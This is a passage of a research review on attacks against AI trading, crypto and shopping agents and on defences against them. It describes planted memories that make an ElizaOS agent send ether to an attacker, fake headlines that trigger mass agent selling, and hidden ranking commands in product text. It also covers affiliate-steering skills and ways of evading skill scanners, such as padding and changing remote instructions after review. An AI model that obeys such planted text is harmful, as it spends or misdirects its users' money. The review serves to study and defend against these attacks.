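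| What the attacker changed | Flexible agent's return | Fixed-procedure agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions, to reverse its expectations | 7.8% → 0.9% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
| The record of past trades, by adding false ones | 7.8% → 1.9% | 1.0% → −0.2% |
| The reported current holdings | 7.8% → 9.8% | 0.9% → −61.0% |

The last row contains both the worst loss and a gain. The flexible agent kept being told that it owned no shares of a certain stock, so it bought more each time. The stock happened to rise, and the agent made more money than without the attack while taking much more risk.

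The fixed-procedure agent received the opposite error. It always saw a holding to reduce, so it kept selling. After selling everything it owned, it began selling borrowed shares, which is profitable only if the price falls. The price rose, and the account shrank from $5,000 to $1,929.

In another test, a hijacked data tool reported that Microsoft and Apple shares had each fallen by about 60% in a day. The flexible agent took this for a bargain, spent most of its cash on them, and sold everything when the tool reported a rebound the next day. So an attacker could choose what the agent traded and when. But the agent bought only five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares, far too few to affect either company's price.

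Yan and colleagues measured only what happened to the owner. They also gave the attacker much more access than someone who posts a headline would have. A malicious tool supplier could plausibly provide false prices, but falsifying the agent's holdings requires control over the tool or file that reports them.

### A planted memory

An attacker can sometimes alter an agent's memory without a break-in. ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and talk to people online. It keeps conversations with all users on all platforms in one database, and its agents reread recent entries before they act. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested how a stranger could exploit this shared database.

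They first gave an ElizaOS agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then replied to it on X and asked it to send 0.001 ether to "my other account". It complied, first with worthless test currency and then with real ether worth a few dollars. Marking replies from X as untrusted data stopped this attack, but not when the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. The request on X then resembled something the agent had already done with permission.

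The memory attack started on Discord, a chat platform, where a user sent the agent a long message that imitated its conversation log. The message included a fake order from an administrator to send all future payments to the attacker's address, a fake reply in which the agent agreed, and a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message. When somebody later asked it on X to send 0.001 test ether to a different address, it sent the ether to the attacker's address.

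In this attack, Patlan and colleagues only redirected a payment. A later version of the study opens with a picture of a hypothetical altered trade, in which a user asks the agent to copy another person's trade and the planted memory adds 50-fold leverage, magnifying any gain or loss.

The trading tests used a simulation called CrAIBench, which contains 166 cryptocurrency tasks and 685 attacks. More than half of the tasks and more than half of the attacks concern trading. In one attack, a false memory cites a "security policy" as the reason to exchange ether for a token called PHISH. An attacker who had already acquired such a token cheaply would want the agent to make this purchase.

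False memories worked much better than commands hidden in data the agent retrieved. Such commands almost never succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most resistant of the four models tested, but false memories succeeded 55% of the time. The researchers placed the memories directly in the model's input, so the 55% figure assumes that an attacker has already planted one. All four models date from early 2025 or earlier.

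A warning about harmful instructions gave only partial protection. With Qwen 2.5 14B, a smaller model, it lowered the attack success rate on simple tasks from 85% to 55%. Training the model on examples of false memories lowered the rate to 1.7%, but the training examples and the test attacks both concerned blockchain tasks, so the model might do worse against an unfamiliar attack.

ElizaOS is not the only system that reuses stored text without checking it. Wang and Saxena found that four of the seven trading systems with published code do this with their saved memories. In one of these, TradingAgents, an attacker could use outside text to forge a record of a past decision and the lesson the agent had supposedly learned from it.

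### From a changed decision to a profit

The studies measure three different things, and only one of them lets the agents' trades move the price:

| Study | Changed decisions | Owner's loss | Attacker's profit | Do trades move the price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fake News, Real Crashes* | Measured | Measured, sometimes a gain | Estimated | No |
| *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* | Measured | Measured, sometimes a gain | Not measured | No |
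| *Contagion on the Trading Floor* | Measured as changed forecasts | Measured, sometimes a gain | Not measured | No |
| *TradeTrap* | Described for each attack | Measured, sometimes a gain | Not measured | No |
| *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* | Measured | Measured | Not measured | Yes, in a simulated market |
| *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* | Measured | A transfer worth a few dollars | The same transfer | Not relevant to a transfer |

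None of them measures a profit from trading. The only money that reached an attacker was a small amount of real ether that the ElizaOS agent sent to the researchers' own account, and that theft did not depend on any price.

Wang and Saxena come closest to measuring an attacker's profit, but give only a rough estimate. Each false report of good news made their agent place orders worth about $16,000. They estimate that an order of that size in a thinly traded share would cost the agent an extra $5 to $20 in total by worsening the price it gets. An attacker who had bought beforehand might capture some of that, so a headline that fooled 1,000 agents could be worth roughly $10,000. It would be worth less for the large and mid-sized companies in their test. The attacker would also need capital and a brokerage account.

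That estimate mostly treats each agent's order separately, although many orders arriving together would move the price further. Wang and Saxena simulated this in their other study, using a market for a single stock worth $100 a share, where some traders buy whenever the price falls below $100. They added agents that each held 300 shares, reconsidered their position every four minutes and sold as often as the three 2026 models had in the earlier test.

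A fake report of an SEC investigation then reached almost all the agents. The price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300. In one run with 400 agents, the price dropped from $100 to about $91 and recovered within minutes.

The 400 owners lost an average of 5.2% compared with keeping their shares, or about $1,560 each and $624,000 in total. Much of that money would go to the traders who bought the shares cheaply. An attacker could take part of it by selling borrowed shares before posting the headline and buying them back near the bottom. On 1,000 shares, a fall from $100 to $91 would yield at most about $9,000, and less once the attacker's own trades had moved the price. This profit is hypothetical because the simulation does not include such an attacker.

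The result depends on a thin market and on agents that act at almost the same time. In the simulated market, selling $12 million of the share over ten minutes would lower its price by 2.6%. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agentic accounts that Robinhood reported, but each agent would have to hold $30,000 of the same share. If each held $3,000, it would take about ten times as many agents.

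Timing mattered just as much. When the agents reconsidered their positions at different intervals, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still caused one in 97%. A fake headline could therefore plausibly move a small company's share price if many agents owned the stock, but nothing in these studies suggests that today's agents could move Apple's.

An attacker might be able to trigger selling without a headline. DeepSeek's model often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money. In the simulation, a large sale that would have lowered the price by 2.6% lowered it by 6.7% when 400 DeepSeek agents were present. An attacker who knew this could start the fall by trading, but would need to sell $12 million of shares. Luna never sold on price changes alone, so its agents did not deepen the fall.

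Stock exchanges pause trading after sudden price movements, but the simulated version of this rule never triggered after the fake headline. The rule compares the price with its average over the past five minutes, and the agents sold slowly enough that this average fell too. A simple program that blocked the agents' new orders after the first sharp drop, without waiting for the model, limited the price fall to about 1% on average, instead of nearly 10%.

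Stop-loss orders, a common protection that sells automatically once a loss reaches a set level, made things worse. When the agents had them, each wave of sales triggered the next, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Limits that stopped an agent from trading, rather than making it sell, avoided this.

### Who moved AiXBT's 55 ether?

People often cite one real loss as evidence that outsiders can persuade a trading agent to send them money. On 18 March 2025, AiXBT, an AI agent known for its cryptocurrency commentary on X, sent a stranger 55.5 ether, worth a little over $100,000. Na and colleagues attribute the transfer to "adversarial inputs that steered an agent" into sending funds.

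The source they cite for the incident describes it differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, titles its entry with an attribution of the transfer to alleged fraudulent prompts entered "via AIXBT Dashboard". The agent's maintainer, who posts as rxbt, also said that an intruder had accessed the dashboard and queued two fraudulent replies, and that nobody had manipulated the AI itself.

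The intrusion is therefore the better-supported explanation. The two accounts overlap, because written instructions did trigger the transfer. But the intruder entered them through a control panel meant for the agent's operators, whom the agent is supposed to obey, so even a model that ignored every stranger on X could have sent the money.

The maintainer had an obvious interest in defending the agent, but admitting that someone broke into the dashboard is also embarrassing. Outsiders cannot fully check the maintainer's version of events without the dashboard's access records.

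The ElizaOS experiment is better evidence of what a stranger can do with words alone, since the researchers needed only a public reply or a Discord message. AiXBT's loss shows what can happen when someone steals access to an agent that can spend money without approval. It was also a direct theft and didn't involve front-running or pushing up a price.

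## Which defences work, and against which part of the attack?

Most defences protect one point between the attacker's text and the user's money, so an attacker who gets in elsewhere avoids them. For example, a filter on messages from X would not have prevented the loss of AiXBT's ether, because the intruder apparently wrote to the agent through its operators' dashboard. The earliest of these points is the marketplace, before anyone installs anything.

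### What a skill scanner looks for

After a wave of malicious skills in early February 2026, ClawHub began checking submissions with VirusTotal and ClawScan. These were the main checks between February and May, when Unit 42 found its five unblocked skills.

Scanners of this type look for signs of a break-in, such as known malware, a disguised command, or a script that reads a password file and then contacts a server. The money-radar skill contained a command that downloaded a list and a sentence telling the agent to use the links in it. A skill that fetches train times and links to the railway's own booking page would look much the same. The two skills differ in who earns money from the links and whether the user knows, and a scanner cannot determine either from the code.

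*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) measured a related weakness, the failure of scanners to flag written instructions that loosen human oversight, such as telling an agent to skip a safeguard. Cisco's scanner, run offline without a language model, flagged 1.6% of these instructions, and every one it flagged told the agent to ignore previous instructions. NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged 28%. Neither scanner flagged any instruction to skip a safeguard.

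The scanners also wrongly flagged instructions that tightened oversight. These made up between 23% and 29% of their flags, except for Cisco's scanner when it used a language model, where the share was 13%. A publisher who adds "ask the user before paying" could therefore make a skill look more suspicious.

The researchers also put their own questions about oversight to GPT-5.4, the model the scanners used, and concluded that the scanners were limited more by their questions than by the model. A scanner could ask who profits if the agent obeys and whether the user will be told. These questions might have caught money-radar, but they would also flag many honest comparison services.

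In *A Finger on the Scale*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an attack closer to affiliate injection. They built skills that do the advertised job and return answers in the right format, but push the agent's decisions towards a goal the user doesn't know about. The skills contain no explicit command to choose the attacker's target. The scanners they tried did not detect the skills, and the steering also worked on other models without further tuning.

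Li and colleagues recommend auditing how agents behave with a skill. For money-radar, a reviewer could ask an agent the same hundred questions about banks with and without the skill, then compare the banks it names and the identifiers in its links. This takes far more work than reading a file, because the reviewer must run the agent many times and account for random variation in its answers.

Reading a skill's instructions is comparatively quick. In *Scan Before You Install* (2026), a language model reviewed the written instructions of 1,553 skills in 55 minutes, at a median of 5.3 seconds each. On a benchmark of 556 cases, the full scanner found a larger share of the bad skills than four rivals did. Its misses were concentrated in cases without obvious signs of malice, which would include a skill that merely favours certain links.

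That review left out another 34 skills because their instructions were longer than 120,000 characters. Attackers already exploit such limits. One malware skill in Unit 42's report put its harmful command at the top of a file and followed it with 22 MB of padding, since many scanners skip very large files. A marketplace can close this gap by refusing to publish anything its scanner cannot read in full.

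### Honest labels and known publishers

A marketplace can also compare what a skill does with what its publisher says it does. *Trust No Skill* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026), also from Unit 42, did this for all 49,943 skills listed in the OpenClaw registry in early 2026. It sorted behaviour into 29 capabilities, such as using the network or reading credentials, and passed a skill if the publisher's declaration covered everything the skill did.

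About 80% of the skills had at least one mismatch. Wu and colleagues attributed 81.1% of the mismatches they classified to developer oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. Financial, destructive and social-engineering threats together made up less than 1% of the hostile group. That may mean financial schemes were rare, or that a method built around technical capabilities seldom detects them. The results are also a classifier's predictions, and nobody ran the skills to confirm an attack.

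This test works against a skill that is described as a calendar but steals passwords. It does little against money-radar, whose SKILL.md disclosed the download and the referral tracking. Unit 42's advice to monitor a skill's network traffic and compare it with the documentation has the same limitation, because the connection to laosji.net was documented.

Checking publishers helps mainly against impostors and repeat offenders. A digital signature on a skill would prove which account released the file and that nobody had altered it since. But the publisher of money-radar could have signed it truthfully, so the signature would only have made the publisher easier to trace and ban.

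### When the instructions change after review

A review covers only the text that exists at the time. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers submitted a harmless-looking skill to a community collection, whose maintainers reviewed and accepted it. The researchers advertised the skill on Instagram to professionals without technical training. It sent agents to a documentation page that the researchers controlled, and once enough people had installed the skill, the researchers added harmful instructions to that page. None of the scanners they had run on the skill found a problem.

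The same group scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 of them, about one in eight, relied on at least one outside source of instructions that was not guaranteed to stay the same. Together, these skills had been installed 6.7 million times. A reviewer cannot know which of the sources will change for the worse, though most may never do so.

One remedy is to record a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes whenever the file does. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a design in which an agent cannot alter a skill during a session without human approval. The system logs the skill's hash before and after each approved change, and somebody must verify the new version before the next session.

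This protects the skill's own files, but not a remote list like money-radar's. A marketplace would have to extend the rule to such lists, either by making publishers include them in the skill or by recording their hashes too. Each change to a bank's offer would then have to wait for a review. That delay is a real drawback for a service that compares financial products, though users might accept day-old advice if they knew somebody had checked it.

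### Proposed rules for shopping plugins

Affiliate marketing has the same problem with browser extensions. Edelman and James Little, an affiliate-industry veteran, address it in a draft code of conduct, which they announced in *Code of Conduct for Affiliate Marketing Software*. Proposed rule 9.3 would require an extension to make its key decisions inside its own code, without consulting a server. Testers could then study the code and expect it to behave the same way for everyone.

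Edelman found that CNET Shopping had an arrangement similar to Phia's remote switch. The extension could open an affiliate link when a shopper closed its pop-up, but only if the server had supplied one, and only once an hour for each merchant. A tester who tried the same merchant twice in ten minutes might conclude that the first result was a mistake. Edelman also rejects Phia's claim that affiliate networks had verified its compliance, because a network that finds no violation still cannot know what the server does for other users.

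Proposed rule 5.2 would make shopping plugins deal directly with merchants, using affiliate accounts that belong to the company behind the software. CNET Shopping's coupons earned commissions through 23 accounts on Impact, 17 on Rakuten, 12 on CJ and 11 on Awin. A merchant that wanted to stop paying for CNET Shopping's traffic would struggle to find all these accounts. Edelman concedes that extensions could be justified in using one intermediary for their smaller relationships.

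The code is still a proposal, open for comment and in need of networks to sign up, according to Hello Partner's *New Affiliate Code of Conduct Aims to Standardise Software Guidance*. Little blames part of the trouble on vague older rules, many of which refer to "a session" without defining one. Standards from the trade body PMA similarly require a deliberate click and require software to stand down for the rest of the session after another affiliate's referral.

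Applied to agents, rule 9.3 would forbid money-radar's remote list. The rule would be harder to apply to the agent itself, because the language model usually runs on a company's server and can answer the same question differently each time. Rule 5.2 would be easier to apply. If each commission-earning skill had one affiliate account in its publisher's name, a merchant could see what the skill earned and cut it off.

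A skill marketplace could also borrow from Google's *Chrome Web Store policy updates*. Besides a user action and a real benefit, Google requires an extension to disclose its affiliate programme on the store page, in the interface and before installation. Disclosure in the interface would have mattered most for money-radar, because the person reading the advice would see it. But Amazon Ads Blocker had a page in Google's store while it was replacing other people's affiliate tags, so a rule also needs enforcement.

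### Detectors and trained models

Once a skill is installed or a web page is open, the next chance to stop the attack is when the agent reads the text. At that point a detector, usually a small model, can label each piece of text as an attack or harmless before the main model sees it. Detectors need little compute and work with any agent. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) points out that they are useful only if they almost never raise a false alarm, and that many existing ones are not accurate enough.

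If a detector flags 1% of harmless reviews and an agent reads 50 reviews before buying a kettle, about 40% of shopping trips with no attack will include a false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. If the agent stops at each alarm, the user will soon switch the detector off. If the agent silently drops the flagged review, the harm is small, but sellers would then have a reason to write listings that make the detector remove criticism.

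Training the main model to ignore such instructions adds no step when the agent runs, and it can stop the model from obeying a command that a detector has missed. However, Jacob and colleagues note that attackers can defeat both methods by trying different wording until something works. They can do this even if they see only the model's answers. A low success rate against a fixed list of attacks therefore does not guarantee protection against someone who keeps rewriting.

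Training seems to have helped a great deal against blunt commands, which almost never worked in the experiment with planted search results. The pages whose false claims did work contained no commands, so a detector trained to find commands would probably miss them. Some models resisted the false claims too, but the experiment does not show which part of their training was responsible.

### Turning reviews into numbers

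Some defences work even when the model fails to recognise an attack. In privilege separation, one model chooses the actions and never reads untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Even if an attacker uses a web page to take full control of the quarantined model, that model cannot spend money.

The simplest version also withholds the quarantined model's findings from the model that acts. That suits an assistant that summarises emails for a person to read, but a shopping agent's choice depends on whether the reviews are good. Jacob and colleagues therefore let the quarantined model pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, and choices from a list fixed in advance. None of these can hold a sentence such as "buy the plastic kettle". Designers must also keep lists of numbers short, because an attacker could encode a message in a long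 one.

In the shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The agent that makes the purchase receives only the median scores and the number of reviews. If a kettle's support scores are 9, 8, 8 and 7, and a fifth review with a planted command scores 0, the median remains 8.

The test used GPT-4o on 500 requests in WebShop. The planted review claimed that the item on the page was a banned substance and told the agent to leave and buy something else. It did not promote a product.

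| | Ordinary agent | Agent that sees only review scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Request fully met, without an attack | 21.8% | 22.4% |

The attack rate counts only products that the agent would otherwise have chosen. The defence did not measurably reduce quality here, but both agents met fewer than a quarter of the requests in full, so it might harm a stronger shopping agent more. For an agent that repairs software, the same approach reduced the success rate from 68.3% to 45.0%, because a few numbers and categories leave out much of the information in a bug report. Every agent of this type also needs at least two models and a data format designed for its task.

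The 0% applies to commands, but a false review that praises a bad kettle can earn a support score of 10 even when the scoring works as intended. Suppose three real customers gave a kettle scores of 2, 3 and 4. Two fake reviews scoring 10 raise the median only from 3 to 4, but four raise it to 10. The median therefore protects a product with hundreds of real reviews much better than a new one with three.

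Jacob and colleagues also converted only the reviews. The buying agent still reads the rest of the product page as ordinary text, including the description, which a seller may have written. In their threat model, only reviewers are attackers, so the defence doesn't stop a dishonest seller from putting the same command in the description.

### Why the seller's words still matter

A designer could also convert the description into fields for price, capacity and colour. Those may be enough to choose a 1.7-litre kettle under 50 dollars, but no standard field records whether a lamp suits a small, old-fashioned bedroom. To judge that, the agent has to read the seller's description or look at the seller's photograph, both produced by somebody who profits from the sale.

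A seller can enter false information even in a strictly limited field. If the seller lists a 1.5-litre kettle as holding 1.7 litres, the number passes every format check. The design stops the seller from giving the agent orders, but the agent must still decide whether to believe the seller. To decide, it needs other evidence, such as a laboratory test or a record of returns, and an attacker may have written some of that evidence too.

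### Fixing the steps in advance

Piet and colleagues propose a related design called compile-and-execute. A model writes the whole program before it sees any web content, rather than choosing each action after reading the latest page. Ordinary software then runs the program.

For the kettle, the program might search the shop, discard anything over 50 dollars or the wrong size, sort the rest by rating and put the first one in the basket. An instruction in a review to ignore the budget has no effect, because the price check is a line of code. A referral link in a review doesn't work either, because the program never takes its next address from the text of a page. If a step requires judgement, the program can call a quarantined model, which returns a value and cannot add new steps.

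Piet and colleagues assessed 860 tasks from WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents. They judged that a fixed program could handle 699 (81%) without a language model at run time. The other 161 needed a model to interpret text within a fixed program. These included 38 of the 192 tasks on the shopping site. One asked for the cheapest dock with at least 11 slots, and it needed a model because sellers wrote the number of slots in different ways.

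Six people produced these figures by reading the tasks, without running an agent on them. The figures also depend on the assumption that every website offers a complete set of functions for programs to call. In practice, the existing interface of WebArena's forum supported only 33% of the forum's tasks. Somebody would have to build and maintain a complete interface for each shop. If a language model builds these interfaces by reading live pages, a planted review could corrupt a function that every later purchase uses.

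An attacker can still influence the values. A program that sorts by rating will buy whatever has the best rating, including a product whose seller paid for reviews. Piet and colleagues distinguish this outcome manipulation from hijacking, and their design limits the damage but does not eliminate it. The design also does not help if the user has installed a malicious skill. The model would presumably read the skill before writing the program, and the links it promotes would become part of the plan.

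### What a signed purchase proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in September 2025, protects the payment. It relies on digital signatures, which let anyone check that a particular person approved a particular document and that nobody has changed it since. The user signs three documents, called mandates:

| Mandate | What it records |
|---|---|
| Intent | What the user wants to buy |
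| Cart | The chosen item, its price and the delivery details |
| Payment | Permission to pay the merchant |

The merchant checks all three before it takes the money, so it will catch an attacker who raises the price or swaps the product after the user has signed. The records would also help in a dispute over what the user authorised.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested an attack that takes place before the signature. They built an AP2 shopping system on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials without an attack, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. They then hid an instruction like "always rank this product first" in one product's description. The system ranked that product first in all ten of these trials, and in six of them the choice clearly conflicted with something the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand.

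All the resulting mandates were valid. The signature proved that the user had approved those shoes, but it could not show that the agent had compared the alternatives fairly. The user never saw the ranking the agent would have produced without the hidden sentence.

With only ten trials on one request, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. The model dates from 2025, and such a crude command might not work on a newer one. Debi and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the product came first in the ranking, so the test did not measure how many people would have rejected the shoes when asked to sign. Their argument doesn't depend on the exact rate, because the signature is applied after the product is chosen and cannot correct that choice.

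The cart mandate, as Debi and colleagues describe it, also does not record whether anyone earns a commission. The merchant usually knows which affiliate it will credit, so it could add this information to the cart before the user signs. A shopper who saw "5% to lampblog7" would at least know somebody was being paid. This would be easier than teaching every agent to recognise an affiliate link, but merchants would have to agree to it.

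Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* describes two ways criminals might exploit Google's newer Universal Commerce Protocol, which is compatible with AP2. Both scenarios are hypothetical and were written with help from language models. Unit 42 reports no test or real case of either.

In one attack, an agent visits a discount site with hidden instructions to add a 100-dollar gift card for the attacker to the user's cart. If the payment screen shows only a total, the user may mistake the extra 100 dollars for tax and fees and approve it. The obvious protection is for the wallet to list every item directly from the document the user is about to sign, so that the agent cannot leave any out.

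In the other, a product page tells the agent to skip the return check and request an instant refund with a fake tracking number. The shop loses the money, and it can protect itself by refusing any refund without a real delivery scan. A shop that lets the customer's software skip that check would be open to fraud even without AI.

### Checks on the link

At the last stage, when the agent hands over or opens a link, a browser or the agent could remove any affiliate identifier from the address. This would work if the identifier is a separate part of the address, such as "tag=lampblog7". It fails if the link first goes through a network that records the click and then forwards the visitor. The software would then have to discard the link and find the shop's address independently.

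Removing every affiliate identifier also takes money from honest reviewers. The blogger who tested the lamp would lose the same 5 dollars as an attacker. If an agent recommends a worse bank because of its referral fee, removing the identifier leaves the bad recommendation in place and removes the clue to why the agent made it. Showing the commission may therefore be more useful than hiding it, provided the notice appears beside the recommendation.

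Checking the recommendation against an independent source has some experimental support, from Zscaler's test with the real DeBank site and from the trading system in which a separate agent compared the analysts' reports. But several false pages that seemed to agree fooled search agents more often than a single false page did, so users can trust the comparison only as far as they have reason to believe the sources are independent.

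Merchants and affiliate networks can run their own checks. Edelman proposes that networks compare the IP address and browser type recorded at the first click with those recorded at the purchase. If both differ for nearly all of an affiliate's sales, somebody is probably passing stolen links to strangers. Agents would complicate this test, because an agent might click the link from a company's server and leave its user to pay at home, in which case both would also differ.

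Edelman has also argued since 2008 for delaying payments to new or otherwise risky affiliates. A delay gives investigators time and forces fraudsters who pay for traffic to risk more money before they earn any. Neither measure would identify a biased recommendation that leads to a genuine click, but a delay would let a merchant withhold the commission if somebody exposed the skill in the meantime.

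### Checks on the purchase or trade

User confirmation is the most familiar safeguard, but the studies of planted reviews and tool descriptions did not test it. It should work well against an obviously wrong purchase, such as three coffee grinders instead of one. It is much weaker against a $48 kettle that meets the request, because the user sees a reasonable product but not the $40 alternative. Showing the two closest alternatives on the confirmation screen would let the user compare them, although the agent would have to choose those alternatives honestly.

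A spending limit restricts the size of a loss but does not improve the assistant's choice. It would have blocked the $5,000 PayPal request on one of the pages Unit 42 found, but not the $3 licence fee on the page Zscaler found. Spending limits and maximum trade prices need to be set in the payment system or the broker's software, where text that deceives the model cannot change them.

How well these controls protect a trading agent depends on whether the attacker reacts to its order or causes it:

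| Control | Attacker who sees the order coming | Attacker who caused the order | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limit (slippage tolerance) | Reduces the profit or cancels the trade | Little effect if the attacker bought earlier | Calculated from how pools set prices |
| Private order submission | Helps if nobody leaks the order | No effect | Mixed results in real markets |
| Pause after a sharp fall | Limits losses from a wave of selling | The same | Tested in one simulated market |
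| List of permitted assets | Little effect | Blocks tokens that are not on the list | Untested |

The price limit fails against a patient attacker because it compares the final price with the price quoted just before the trade. In the earlier example of a pool with 1,000 SOL, the attacker's purchase reduced the agents' share from 85,923 tokens to 84,302. If the attacker buys a second before the agents, they would receive 1.9% less than their quote, so a 1% tolerance cancels the trade. If the attacker bought the day before and nobody has traded since, the exchange quotes 84,302 tokens and delivers that amount, so the tolerance doesn't cancel the trade.

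Private submission is meant to hide an order from other traders until it executes, but Heimbach and colleagues found sandwich attacks on protected trades, which suggests that orders still leak or can be guessed. An attacker who planted the instruction to buy doesn't need to see the order, because they already expect it.

A list of permitted assets, enforced outside the model, is probably the better protection against planted trades. An attacker needs a thinly traded token to make much money from a few dozen agents, and an owner can exclude such tokens with one rule. But the list also restricts people who want their agents to buy new tokens, and they are the most exposed to this kind of scheme.
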